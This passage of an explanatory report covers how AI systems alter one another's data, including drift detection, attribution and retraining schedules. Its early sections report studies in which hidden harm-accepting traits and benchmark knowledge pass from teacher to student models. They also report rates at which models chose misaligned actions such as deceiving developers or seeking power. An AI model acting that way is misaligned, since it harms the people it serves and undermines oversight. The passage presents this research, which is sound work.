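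IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harmful option in 28% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 52% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. Much of this difference came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different continuations, often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving those tokens out of training cut the gap from 23 to 10 percentage points. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect, and later safety training did not reliably undo it. Fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour made students less likely to avoid harm. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, made them more likely to avoid it, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than the student of the original model.

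The strength of the effect depends on the pair of models. When Tang and Yen used teachers based on a Mistral model, Granite's behaviour hardly differed from one teacher to another. The amount of generated data may matter too. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a measure of the hidden trait in the student rose from 2.0 with 10,000 generated examples to 8.5 with 60,000.

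Knowledge of test questions can spread in the same way. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that teacher models fine-tuned on benchmark questions raised their student models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, even when the students trained only on number sequences. A developer could therefore get an inflated score even if its training data never included the test questions.

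In all these experiments, the generated data that each student trained on came from one teacher at a time. Web text mixes the output of many models with human writing, so a single model's traits would probably be much weaker there. The results apply more directly to a developer that trains on a large set of answers from one rival's model.

### Text about how AI systems behave

One company's model can also affect another's through what people write about it. News reports, research papers and fiction describe AI systems that lie or resist shutdown, and later models train on those descriptions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes models behave worse. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. They gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which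 was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or seeking power. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before the models had any training as assistants.

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios also used to generate documents | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
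| About 1% extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, generated the extra documents. The good examples greatly reduced misaligned choices, and this effect extended to new scenarios and persisted after further training. When the researchers trained all four models as assistants and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

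The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding more of them had no effect on the held-back scenarios, and after assistant training the model that had seen them chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. With only one model of each kind, the rise from 45% to 51% could also be chance variation between training runs. Removing most discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including much that was not about misbehaviour. The test also measured choices between two written options, and a model may behave differently when it can act.

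### Why deliberate use of generated text often helps

Developers deliberately train models on generated text because it can improve them. Tang and Yen's student models nearly always scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after learning from a larger model's answers. Vu and colleagues note that Microsoft used synthetic data to fill gaps in the mathematical training of its Phi models.

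Much of the benefit comes from selecting which outputs to train on. If a model solves 60% of a set of maths problems and the developer keeps only the answers that match an answer key, nearly all of the training data is correct. The key adds information that the model did not have, much as human text does in the graph theorem. Running generated code to see whether it works also adds information. The chatbot text that web crawlers collect has usually had no such check.

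Selection removes only the faults that the developer checks for. Tang and Yen trained student models only on answers that had passed a check for correctness, but the training still changed how willing the models were to risk harming people.

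## Detecting the shift and finding its cause

When a developer's cars start braking harder, or its forecasts keep turning out wrong, it first has to establish that its data have changed. Standard statistical detectors can often do this. Finding out whether a rival caused the change is much harder, because a detector only compares old data with new, and a lot besides the rival's launch may have happened in between.

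### Watching a model's errors

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. After each prediction, it takes in only whether the prediction was right. Let $p_i$ be the share of the first i predictions that were wrong, with standard deviation

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

DDM stores the values $p_{min}$ and $s_{min}$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. It gives a warning when $p_i + s_i$ reaches $p_{min} + 2s_{min}$, and raises the alarm when

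$$p_i + s_i \geq p_{min} + 3s_{min}$$

A model that keeps learning from stable data should make fewer errors over time, so a clear rise suggests that the data have changed.

Suppose a model gets 10% of its first 1,000 predictions wrong, and its error rate then jumps to 20%. If the errors are evenly spread, the warning comes about 106 predictions after the jump and the alarm after about 240. If the jump came after 10,000 predictions instead, the alarm would take about 640, because $p_i$, the measured error rate, is an average over the model's whole history. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) reports that a later variant fixes this by discarding old results.

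DDM does not detect a shift that leaves the error rate unchanged or lowers it. For example, it would miss the change if a rival filled the streets with slow, predictable vehicles and a car's forecasts became more accurate as a result.

### Comparing samples of inputs

Other detectors ignore the model's errors and compare a sample of old inputs with a sample of new ones. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two data points are. The kernel turns each sample into a single point in an abstract space, and *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) defines MMD as the distance between the two points. With x and x′ drawn from the old data and y and y′ from the new, its square is

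$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample but only 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2.

To decide whether 0.2 is large, the detector pools the two samples, splits them again at random and recalculates MMD². It repeats this many times, as *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) describes, and raises an alarm if the original value is above, say, 95% of the recalculated ones. If nothing has changed, the original split is just one more random split, so false alarms occur at most 5% of the time. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds even for small samples.

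The guarantee covers one test on independent data points. A developer that runs the test every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Driving data are also not independent. Thousands of moments from the same rainy evening resemble one another, so shuffling them in with data from other days makes ordinary variation look like a change.

MMD on inputs also cannot detect pure concept shift. If oncoming cars arrive at the same speeds and distances as before but give way less often, the inputs look the same. Many of the changes MMD does detect are harmless. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that measures of input drift correlate only weakly with loss of performance.

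### When the answers arrive late

A driverless car can detect within seconds whether an oncoming car gave way, but a bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, and until then DDM can't count the prediction as right or wrong. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that detectors like DDM calculate their statistics only on cases with known outcomes. If the delay doesn't depend on the model or the outcome, the error rate is only out of date. But if a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, the error rate is also biased.

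A delay in labels matters more when the data change faster. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) uses simulated streams in which a new relation between input and outcome replaces the old one over 10,000 examples. A label delayed by 2,500 examples arrives while the relation that produced it still partly holds, but one delayed by 20,000 arrives after that relation has gone. In a simulation with Android malware, *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) found that drift detectors greatly improved malware detection when labels came at once but reduced it when labels came late, because each alarm led the model to retrain on outdated examples.

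Monitoring a model's inputs can reveal some shifts before the labels arrive. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, added artificial drift to a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions and simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators that don't need labels detected every case in which the inputs changed, but none in which only the relation between inputs and fraud changed. Fraudsters have good reason to cause the second kind of change by making fraudulent payments look like ordinary ones.

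### What an alarm establishes

An alarm shows that two windows of data differ, and the size of the difference depends on where the detector divides the data. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) give the example of an average that climbs steadily from 0 to 10. A detector that splits the period in the middle compares averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, so it finds only half of the change.

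Some researchers argue that it is usually impossible to check whether an alarm was correct, because real data come without a record of when the underlying process changed. Studies often treat better predictions after an alarm as confirmation, but a model that relearns from recent data may improve even if the alarm was false. On a widely used electricity-price dataset, adding the Drift Detection Method (DDM) to a simple classifier raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 82.4%, but repeating the last observed outcome scored 84.8%.

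Developers can still use detectors to decide whether to look more closely. But an alarm does not show what changed the data, and tools that explain alarms give only a partial answer. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that lists the input features behind a change in a model's performance. For a robotaxi, it might list the speed of oncoming cars. That would narrow the search, but a new rival robotaxi service, a new speed limit or a wet month could have changed those speeds.

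### The CheckerBoard detector

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD), that tests for self-induced shift, which is caused by a system's own predictions. It deliberately varies the predictions and checks whether the data change in response.

In the first stage, the detector replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It groups cases by the value of one feature and gives every case in a group the same prediction. After a set number of cases, called a trial, it swaps the groups' predictions. For example, a bank could approve everyone above a certain income and refuse everyone below it for 1,000 applications, then do the reverse for the next 1,000.

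The second stage compares the first 100 cases in each trial with the last 100 to measure how the mix of cases changed. For each class, the detector records the change separately for cases that the pattern predicted correctly and those it got wrong. In the third stage, the detector compares the two sets of changes using a standard rank test (the Mann–Whitney U test) and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.01.

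The swapping separates the bank's influence from other causes. A recession would also change who applies, but that change would not reverse direction every time the bank reversed its rule. An outside change could still distort the test's result if it happened to move cases from one group to the other within a trial.

Most of the tests used simulated streams of 100,000 cases, in which certain predictions made similar cases more or less common. CB-PDD nearly always detected strong feedback. In one set of runs, it detected moderate feedback half the time and the weakest feedback 4% of the time. With no feedback, it raised an alarm more often than that, in 10% of runs. Across all the experiments, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. The researchers consider this low, but it is far more than a threshold of 0.01 should allow.

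The detector was also tested on three real datasets with artificial feedback added. Detection was nearly perfect for water quality and loan applications, except at the weakest setting. The detector failed completely on credit card fraud. Only 0.172% of those transactions were fraudulent, so a window of 100 would usually contain no fraud.

DDM never detected the feedback in the simulated streams, because the feedback did not increase the model's errors. ADWIN, a detector that compares the averages of older and newer data, did better than CB-PDD when its model caused feedback of its own. But ADWIN reacts to any change, so its alarm would not have shown that the model had caused the change.

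### Whether CB-PDD can identify a rival's effect

CB-PDD can identify only changes that follow the deployer's own forced predictions, although the paper's definition of performative drift is broad enough to include changes caused by someone else's model. If a second bank loosens its lending rules, the first bank's applicants may change, but the change will not match the timing of the first bank's swaps. CB-PDD would therefore treat it as background, like the recession. Similarly, Lee and Zrnic's model mixes a response to the developer's own model with a second part for everything else, which would include a rival's effect.

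The experiments came closest to including a rival model by having a second predictor handle a random share of the cases. When this predictor guessed at random, CB-PDD kept working until the predictor's share reached about three-quarters. When the predictor followed a fixed rule, and so caused feedback of its own, detection dropped once its share reached a quarter. Another influential model can therefore hide the effect of a developer's own model, and CB-PDD does not measure the other model's effect.

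The measured self-induced effect can even include a rival's influence. Suppose the first bank's refusals send people to the second bank, whose approvals encourage their friends to apply to both. CB-PDD would attribute the friends' applications to the first bank alone, because they follow from its refusals.

In principle, the method could measure cross-system shift if the second bank ran an alternating pattern and shared its timetable. The first bank would then check whether its own applicants changed in step with the second bank's swaps. But the pattern requires deliberately wrong decisions, which the researchers acknowledge may be infeasible or unethical. A robotaxi company, for example, would not make its cars drive on false predictions to help a competitor measure shift.

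### Kinds of drift and their signatures

Another approach is to infer the cause from the form of the change. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes data as the product of a causal graph, in which each variable depends on its direct causes and some noise. It distinguishes five types of drift by which part of the graph changes. The examples in the table are invented, for a model that predicts whether an oncoming car will give way. The last three columns summarise the paper's simulation results.

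| Type | Example | Inputs (MMD) | Fitted relation (KL) | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | It rains more often | Rises | Rises | Low to moderate |
| Endogenous | Drivers slow down more in rain than before | Rises | Rises | Moderate to high |
| Confounder | More drivers are in a hurry, so they go faster and give way less | Rises | Rises | Moderate |
| Target | Drivers in the same situation give way less often | No change | Rises | Moderate to high |
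| Structural | A new priority sign starts to affect who gives way | Varies | Varies | Varies |

The KL column uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The researchers trained one simple classifier on the original data and another on recent data, then used the divergence to compare their predictions. The divergence also rose under exogenous drift, where the causal relations had not changed. This is probably because a simple classifier fits differently when its inputs cover a different range.

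Barboza and colleagues conclude that no single measure identifies the type of drift, and their results suggest that even all three together often would not. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift all raise both MMD and KL. They differ only in how much accuracy is lost, and those ranges overlap. Target drift is easy to distinguish when it happens alone, but if rain increases at the same time, MMD rises too and the combination looks like endogenous drift. The researchers caution that a recognisable pattern does not prove which mechanism changed, and that finding out may require experiments or other outside information.

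Even correctly identifying the type of drift would not show whether a rival AI system caused it. Suppose a new robotaxi fleet approaches at different speeds and gives way less often than human drivers. A model that takes the make of car as an input faces exogenous drift. Without that input, the make is a hidden common cause of speed and giving way, so the fleet causes confounder drift. If human drivers become pushier because of the fleet, that is target drift. One launch can cause all three types, but so can events unrelated to a launch.

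### Comparing cities

To tell whether a rival caused a change in its data, a developer needs to estimate what the data would have been without the rival. It can base this estimate on a city where the rival did not launch. For example, a robotaxi company could compare how often its own cars brake hard per 1,000 miles in that city and in one where the rival did launch.

| | Before | After | Change |
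|---|---|---|---|
| City where a rival launches | 4.0 | 5.2 | +1.2 |
| Similar city with no launch | 4.1 | 4.3 | +0.2 |

If the two cities would otherwise have moved alike, the rate in the launch city would have risen to 4.2 anyway, and the launch accounts for the rest:

$$(5.2 - 4.0) - (4.3 - 4.1) = 1.0$$

Economists call this difference-in-differences. In the notation of the first section, the second city helps estimate $D_i(\theta_i, \varnothing)$, the data the company would have without the rival.

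Chance also affects the estimate. If each of the four rates comes from 100,000 miles and braking events are independent, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about 0.2 to 1.8. With a million miles per rate, it narrows to between 0.7 and 1.3. More miles would not show whether the cities' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

### Whether the cities would have moved alike

The company can first check its earlier data. If braking in the launch city was already rising by 0.4 more per period than in the other city, the launch can account for only 0.6 of the 1.0. The company can also repeat the calculation for periods and pairs of cities without a launch. If differences of 1.0 are common there, the original result is weak evidence that the launch affected braking.

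A close match in the past doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, because companies choose when to launch. A rival might launch at the start of the university term, when demand is high. Traffic would change that week for reasons unrelated to robotaxis, and a comparison city with few students would not have the same change.

The launch may also affect the comparison city. Commuters may bring home habits they picked up around the rival's cars. If those habits caused the comparison city's whole increase of 0.2, the true effect in the launch city is 1.2. If the rival instead moved test cars out of the comparison city to supply the launch, that may have reduced braking there, in which case the estimate of 1.0 is too high. A more distant city avoids some of these effects but is likely to differ in weather and roads.

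Simultaneous updates are harder to deal with. If the company installs new software in both cities that month, the subtraction removes the update's effect only if that effect is the same in both cities. An update that makes cars brake earlier for unfamiliar vehicles would have more effect where the rival has just launched. Suppose the launch alone would have added 0.5, the update alone 0.2, and the two together 1.0. The remaining 0.3 exists only because both happened, so no calculation can attribute it to one or the other.

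Launches staggered across several cities make coincidences less likely. If a rival opens in one city in March, another in June and a third in September, and braking rises in each just after its own launch, a national cause such as a change in the weather is a poor explanation. Each city can also serve as a comparison until its own launch, but it is a poor one afterward. If the effect in the March city grows by another 0.6 over the summer, using that city as the comparison for the June city would make a true effect of 1.0 look like 0.4.

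### Fleet size, tagged encounters and control groups

If meeting the rival's cars causes the extra braking, that braking should roughly double when the rival doubles its fleet, at least while the fleet is small. If a software fault takes the rival's cars off the road for a week, the change is even more informative, because its timing probably has little to do with traffic. Braking should drop that week, though it might not drop all the way if human drivers have formed new habits.

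The company can also search its own sensor logs for the rival's vehicles and tag every mile driven near one. Suppose 1% of its miles in the launch city are tagged, with 14 hard-braking events per 1,000 tagged miles and 5.1 per 1,000 other miles. The average is still 5.2, but the higher rate in tagged miles adds only about 0.09 to it. Direct encounters would then explain less than a tenth of the estimated effect of 1.0. The rest would have to come from indirect effects, such as changes in how people drive, or from a flaw in the comparison between cities.

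The company needs to compare the tagged miles with encounters with human-driven cars on the same streets at the same hours, because robotaxis gather on busy streets where every car brakes more. Tagging also depends on how well the company can recognise its rival's cars. A Zoox is easy to recognise, but it is hard to tell whether a Tesla Model Y is driving itself.

A randomised control group would be better still. The company can create one for its own software by keeping the old version in a random tenth of its cars. If those cars also start braking harder, the new version cannot be the direct cause, though it could still be an indirect one, since the cars with the old software now share the streets with updated ones. The company could randomise the rival's presence only if the rival cooperated, for example by operating in each district during randomly chosen weeks.

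### What one developer cannot see

All of these designs need a start date, and the public launch date may be the wrong one because rivals test their cars before opening to passengers. If test cars had already added 0.4 to the "before" rate in the launch city, the comparison would still give 1.0, even though the full effect was 1.4. Software updates are harder to date, because a company can change how its whole fleet behaves overnight without telling anyone.

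A developer that does not know the date can search its data for a sudden change, but searching produces false alarms. If it tests each of the 52 weeks in a year at the 5% level and nothing changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 93%, assuming the tests are independent. A stricter threshold solves that problem but misses smaller effects. If the rival gave the date, the developer would need only one test.

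The rival's logs would include information that outside sensors can't record. When a Cybercab stops in a narrow street, it looks the same from a Waymo whether the Cybercab's software expected the Waymo to go first, a remote operator intervened or a passenger asked to get out. Only Tesla can tell which of these happened. Tesla also knows how many of its cars were on each street at each hour and which software version they were running. Another developer needs this information to relate its own cars' braking to the size of Tesla's fleet.

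In other settings, there may be no place unaffected by the AI system to use for comparison. A share has essentially the same price for every trader, so traders have no second market where they can see what the price would have been without a competitor's algorithm. The exchange and its regulator can see which account placed each order, but other traders usually cannot. Language-model developers have a similar problem finding a comparison, because they all collect text from the same web.

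## When to retrain, and how to prepare for systems not yet met

A developer can retrain on recent data without knowing why the data changed. But each retrain takes time and money, so the developer has to decide how often it is worth doing.

### The best interval for a model that ages steadily

Suppose a retrain costs c, and the daily loss from using an outdated model starts at zero after each retrain and grows by r a day. Over T days the losses add up to rT²/2, so the average cost per day is

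$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{rT}{2}$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{r}}$$

With c = 100 and r = 2, the best interval is 10 days, at a cost of 20 a day. Retraining every 7 or 14 days costs about 21 a day, so a firm that misjudges the interval by this much loses little.

Besides computing, the cost c includes the time of the experts who deploy and maintain the model, the work of collecting and cleaning data, and the risk that comes with any new model (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025, *When to retrain a machine learning model*). If these make c four times as large, the best interval between retrainings doubles.

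### Schedules and alarms

The square-root rule assumes that a model ages steadily, but a rival's launch can make the model worse overnight. A developer might therefore prefer to retrain when a monitoring alarm goes off.

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared a fixed retraining schedule with two kinds of alarm. One alarm triggered a retrain when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other used ADWIN, the detector that compares older and newer averages. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives average accuracy on artificial data after the change began, for a simple linear model that stayed frozen between retrains.

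| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Alternating between two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly did best on sudden and gradual changes. The threshold alarm did better on alternating data, but that difference could be due to chance. Its main problem was that it used 66–77% of its retrains before anything had changed. ADWIN retrained too little, using only 30% of its allowed retrains when the change was gradual.

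Part of this result comes from the settings. The threshold was an error rate of 27% over the last 200 predictions, when the normal rate was about 24%. Chance moves the error rate in a window of 200 by about 3 percentage points up or down, so frequent false alarms were almost inevitable. The change also always began halfway through, when the schedule still had about half its retrains left. A higher threshold might have narrowed the gap, as might a penalty for each retrain instead of a fixed allowance.

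Dasari also simulated the time it takes to train and deploy a model. When this took 520 steps and retrains were scheduled every 500, half the scheduled retrains could not start because the previous one was still under way. With the threshold alarm, the same delay raised accuracy after a sudden change from 49.3% to 71.7%, because it stopped the alarm from wasting its retrains early.

Alarms look better in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which covers nine yearly windows from 2010 to 2018. It assigns a cost of 5 to each retrain and 1 to each recalibration, which adjusts the model's predicted probabilities. Retraining every year cost 45 in total, while acting only on signs of drift cost 12. The model retrained every year ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 66.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the model updated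 only on signs of drift. The paper attributes the cost of 12 to one retrain and two recalibrations, but those would add up to 7. The costs also leave out the harm from wrong predictions, so they cannot show whether the saving was worth the loss of two percentage points.

### Weighing retraining against errors

Regol and colleagues put both costs on one scale. Let e be the cost of an error, N the number of predictions in each period, and α = c/(eN). If a plan has R retrains over T periods, and $\epsilon_t$ is the error rate of the model in use in period t, the plan costs

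$$eN\left(\alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\right)$$

The method forecasts future error rates, both for the current model and for models that the developer could train later. The forecaster is a simple linear regression because it learns from the records of past models, and there are often only 10 to 20 of these. The method then compares the total cost of retraining now with the cost of keeping the current model. It uses the 95th percentile of each cost instead of the average to guard against noisy forecasts.

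The forecasting method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, which concerned flight delays, an earlier cost-based method called CARA did slightly better. On the electricity-price data, when the cost of retraining was high (α = 0.9), the best plan in hindsight had no retrains and the forecasting method averaged 0.1. When the cost was low (α = 0.1), the best plan averaged 5.6 retrains and the forecasting method 2.5, so the method adjusted in the right direction but still retrained too little. ADWIN, an alarm, averaged one retrain in both cases because it does not take cost into account.

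Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of retrains that a developer can check before building anything. If models from consecutive periods never differ in error rate by more than L on the same data, the best plan for T periods has at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrains. With α = 0.9 and L = 0.01, the limit for ten periods is about 0.5, so the best plan has no retrains.

A model's age matters only if it affects the cases the model receives. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) therefore calculates the "staleness cost" from the incoming queries. A driving model that misjudges only Cybercabs, for instance, has almost no staleness cost in a district without any.

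Retail forecasting models can stay accurate long after training. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested up to ten kinds of model on more than 28,000 daily sales series from Walmart and about 15,000 weekly series from online sellers. With one exception, the models' point forecasts lost less than 5% of their accuracy even with no retraining for a year. Forecasts of the range of likely sales did get worse on the Walmart data. Zanotti attributes the small losses in point accuracy to stable demand patterns, which a new competitor's pricing algorithm could change. A related study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), found that retraining less often left forecasts at least as stable. Steadier forecasts should also cause less shift for any system that reacts to them.

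Some reported savings mean little. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained a program to choose when to update a model that predicts flight delays. Compared with a fixed schedule, the program cut total update time by 88%, or about two seconds, and raised the F1 score from 0.17 to 0.21. F1 combines the share of delays caught with the share of warnings that were right. Predicting a delay for every flight would have scored about 0.30.

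### Deploying every update or waiting

The largest effect in Dasari's study came from updating the model slightly after every new case. With these updates, none of 54 comparisons between retraining policies showed a practically important difference, even when one policy was never to retrain fully. The study assumed that the right answer arrives immediately after each prediction, so the result may not apply to a bank that waits months to learn which borrowers default.

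Constant updating can also change the data. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), the model takes a small training step after every data point. "Greedy" deployment puts each new version into use at once, while "lazy" deployment releases a version only after many steps. The training steps are the same in both, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out.

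In the 2020 paper's experiments, greedy deployment generally did better when the data responded weakly to the model, and lazy deployment did better when the data responded strongly. This is probably because waiting only delays improvements if the data hardly respond, but if they respond strongly, each release changes the data the developer is learning from, and waiting lets the developer first learn how the data look under the current model.

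### Two firms that disturb each other's data

The experiments on schedules and costs used data that changed in the same way whatever model was in use. An example with invented numbers shows what could happen when firms' retraining affects one another. Suppose that each time a rival retrains, a firm's daily loss goes up by δ until the firm retrains too. If the rival retrains every T′ days, the firm's average drift is

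$$r = r_0 + \frac{\delta}{T'}$$

Let c = 100, r₀ = 2 and δ = 10 for both firms. Each takes the other's interval as given and follows the square-root rule. They end up with the same interval T, which satisfies

$$r_0T^2 + \delta T = 2c$$

The solution is an interval of about 7.8 days, which costs each firm 25.6 a day. If both waited 10 days, each firm's cost would fall to 25.0 a day. When the intervals are equal, each firm meets one rival update per interval, whatever its length, so the rival adds 5 a day in both cases. If both firms retrain more often than every 10 days, they only add cost, but neither gains by slowing down alone.

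A loss of 0.6 a day is small, but it grows when rivals cause most of the drift. With ten rivals instead of one, each firm would retrain every 1.9 days and pay 104 a day. If all the firms retrained every 10 days, each would pay 70 a day.

The effect disappears if a rival that waits twice as long makes a change twice as big, because its updates then cause the same drift per day at any interval. It reverses if updates make the rival easier to predict, as when new software stops a robotaxi from hesitating oddly. With δ = −10, each firm would wait 12.8 days, though both would again do better if they each waited 10.

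The order of updates can matter more than their frequency. If both firms retrain every 10 days and the first always retrains just after the second, the first avoids nearly all the loss from its rival's updates. The second loses 10 a day to the first firm's updates instead of 5. This assumes that the first firm can learn its rival's new behaviour at once.

### What retraining cannot fix

A developer may have little data on a rival's new behaviour. Suppose a company's cars meet a new kind of robotaxi on narrow streets five times a day, and the robotaxi gives way 30% of the time. After four days, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 20 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 4 points takes 100 days, and by then the rival may have changed its software again.

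Safety testing also takes time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the usual process for systems that could hurt people. Independent testers check the model, and if it fails, the developers go back to gather more data or revise the requirements. The developers must also keep updating a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe, for as long as the system is in use.

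If testing takes d days, a model's training data are already d days old when it enters service. In the simple model above, this adds rd to the daily cost. With r = 2, a week of testing adds 14 a day to the original 20, and retraining more often does not reduce this added cost.

After a developer deploys a retrained model, its rivals retrain on data that include the new model's behavior. The developer's and rivals' models may or may not stabilize, and even Farina and Perdomo's broad guarantee covers only the average over all the models a developer has used. Retraining on last month's traffic also cannot prepare a self-driving car for a competitor that launches next month.

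### Practising with unfamiliar partners

A developer can prepare for unknown systems by training its own system with many kinds of partners. These might include older versions of the same model, models trained from different starting points, and imitations of rival systems built from sensor logs. Variety matters more than volume in this training.

Suppose two agents must agree on how to split 100 units or both get nothing. Every counterpart that one agent meets in training accepts 40 or more, so it learns to keep 60. After 200 deals without a refusal, the usual statistics put the chance of refusal below about 1.5%. Then a rival releases an agent that insists on at least 50. If half of all counterparts are now of this kind, keeping 60 earns 30 on average, while keeping 50 would earn 50. The 200 deals were evidence about only one kind of negotiator, so the 1.5% figure was far too low.

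Counting the kinds of partner an agent has been tested with gives a more realistic estimate of its risk of failing with a new kind. If an agent succeeds with all 10 kinds chosen at random, the chance that it fails with the next kind could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 100 kinds, that upper limit falls to 3%. Both limits assume that future partners resemble the ones in the sample, and a competitor's new design may not.

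Variety also has a drawback. An agent that always keeps 50 units gives up 10 whenever its counterpart would have accepted 40. It could avoid this loss by working out which kind of counterpart it faces, but that takes time and may fail in a short negotiation.

Developers need to test a system with partners that took no part in its training. Hodge and colleagues describe the same precaution for ordinary data, where developers collect the verification set separately and keep it from the model during training. Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, was an early benchmark of this kind for agents. Researchers train a group of agents in simple games and then test them with unfamiliar agents in more than 80 scenarios.

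In 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers still built and tested AI systems in isolation. Such tests would probably have missed the problem in their driving experiment, where two copies of GPT-3.5 with opposite rules for emergency vehicles usually failed to clear a path. GPT-3.5 is now years old, and current models may be better at detecting when a partner follows a different rule.

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. In its simulation, two cars meet in a corridor with room for only one, and one of them has to pull into a side space. When both cars followed the same plan for who would pull over, they succeeded in all 100 runs, so testing either plan against itself would show no problem. When the cars followed different plans, they failed in all 100.

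Ten software versions make 55 pairings, counting each version with itself. Testing every pairing 100 times would take 5,500 simulations for a single type of street. A developer can cut the 55 pairings to 10 by testing only its newest version, against itself and the nine others.

### Breaking a deadlock without communication

Qi and colleagues also propose a way for two cars to settle who goes first when neither knows the other's plan. Each car keeps a number, called its opinion, whose sign determines its role. In the paper's simplest example, two robots must choose different charging bays, and robot i's opinion $z_i$ changes at the rate

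$$\dot{z}_i = -3z_i + 3\tanh\big(3(z_i - z_j)\big)$$

The first term pulls the opinion back towards zero. The second pushes it away from the other robot's opinion $z_j$, with a strength that levels off because tanh never goes above 1 or below −1. Let D be the difference between the two opinions. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\dot{D} = -3D + 6\tanh(3D) \approx 15D \quad \text{when } D \text{ is small}$$

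A tiny difference therefore grows fast, from 0.001 to 0.1 in about 0.3 units of time. The opinions settle near 1 and −1, and the robots take different bays. Exactly equal opinions would stay equal, but small differences in starting position or sensor noise prevent that. Two identical robots can end up in different roles, which is impossible if both follow the same fixed rule from mirror-image positions.

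A car cannot observe another car's opinion directly, so it estimates it by checking which of the sensible manoeuvres open to the other car best matches that car's speed and direction. If the other car has firmly committed to a role, its opinion does not change, and the first car takes the opposite role.

The table shows how often each pairing cleared the corridor in 100 simulated runs. A car following the priority rule gives way if the other car is closer to the narrow part.

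| First car | Second car: plan A | Second car: plan B | Second car: priority rule | Second car: opinion method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100% | 0% | 52% | 100% |
| Plan B | 0% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Priority rule | 48% | 51% | 76% | 100% |
| Opinion method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even with every car using it, the priority rule failed in 24% of runs, mostly when the cars were at nearly equal distances and noise led them to different conclusions. In another simulation, two robot arms sorted cubes across a shared table. They succeeded in all 20 trials with the opinion method, in 11 with a fixed leader and in 3 with no coordination.

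Even with no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, so a fleet with 1,000 such meetings a day could have up to about 30 jams a day. Qi and colleagues also did not compare their method with cars that simply retry at random. They argue that random disturbances offer no guarantee and may be unsafe, but a comparison would have shown how much their more complicated method improves on random retries.

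The guarantee requires both cars to use the same set of acceptable outcomes, and each to do its part in one of them. The corridor simulation also gives each car the other's destination, whereas a real Waymo has no information about where a Zoox is going or whether its software permits reversing. The method covers only two cars with two options, so it offers no guarantee for a standoff like the one in Austin, which involved three cars.

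### What to do when the partner is still unfamiliar

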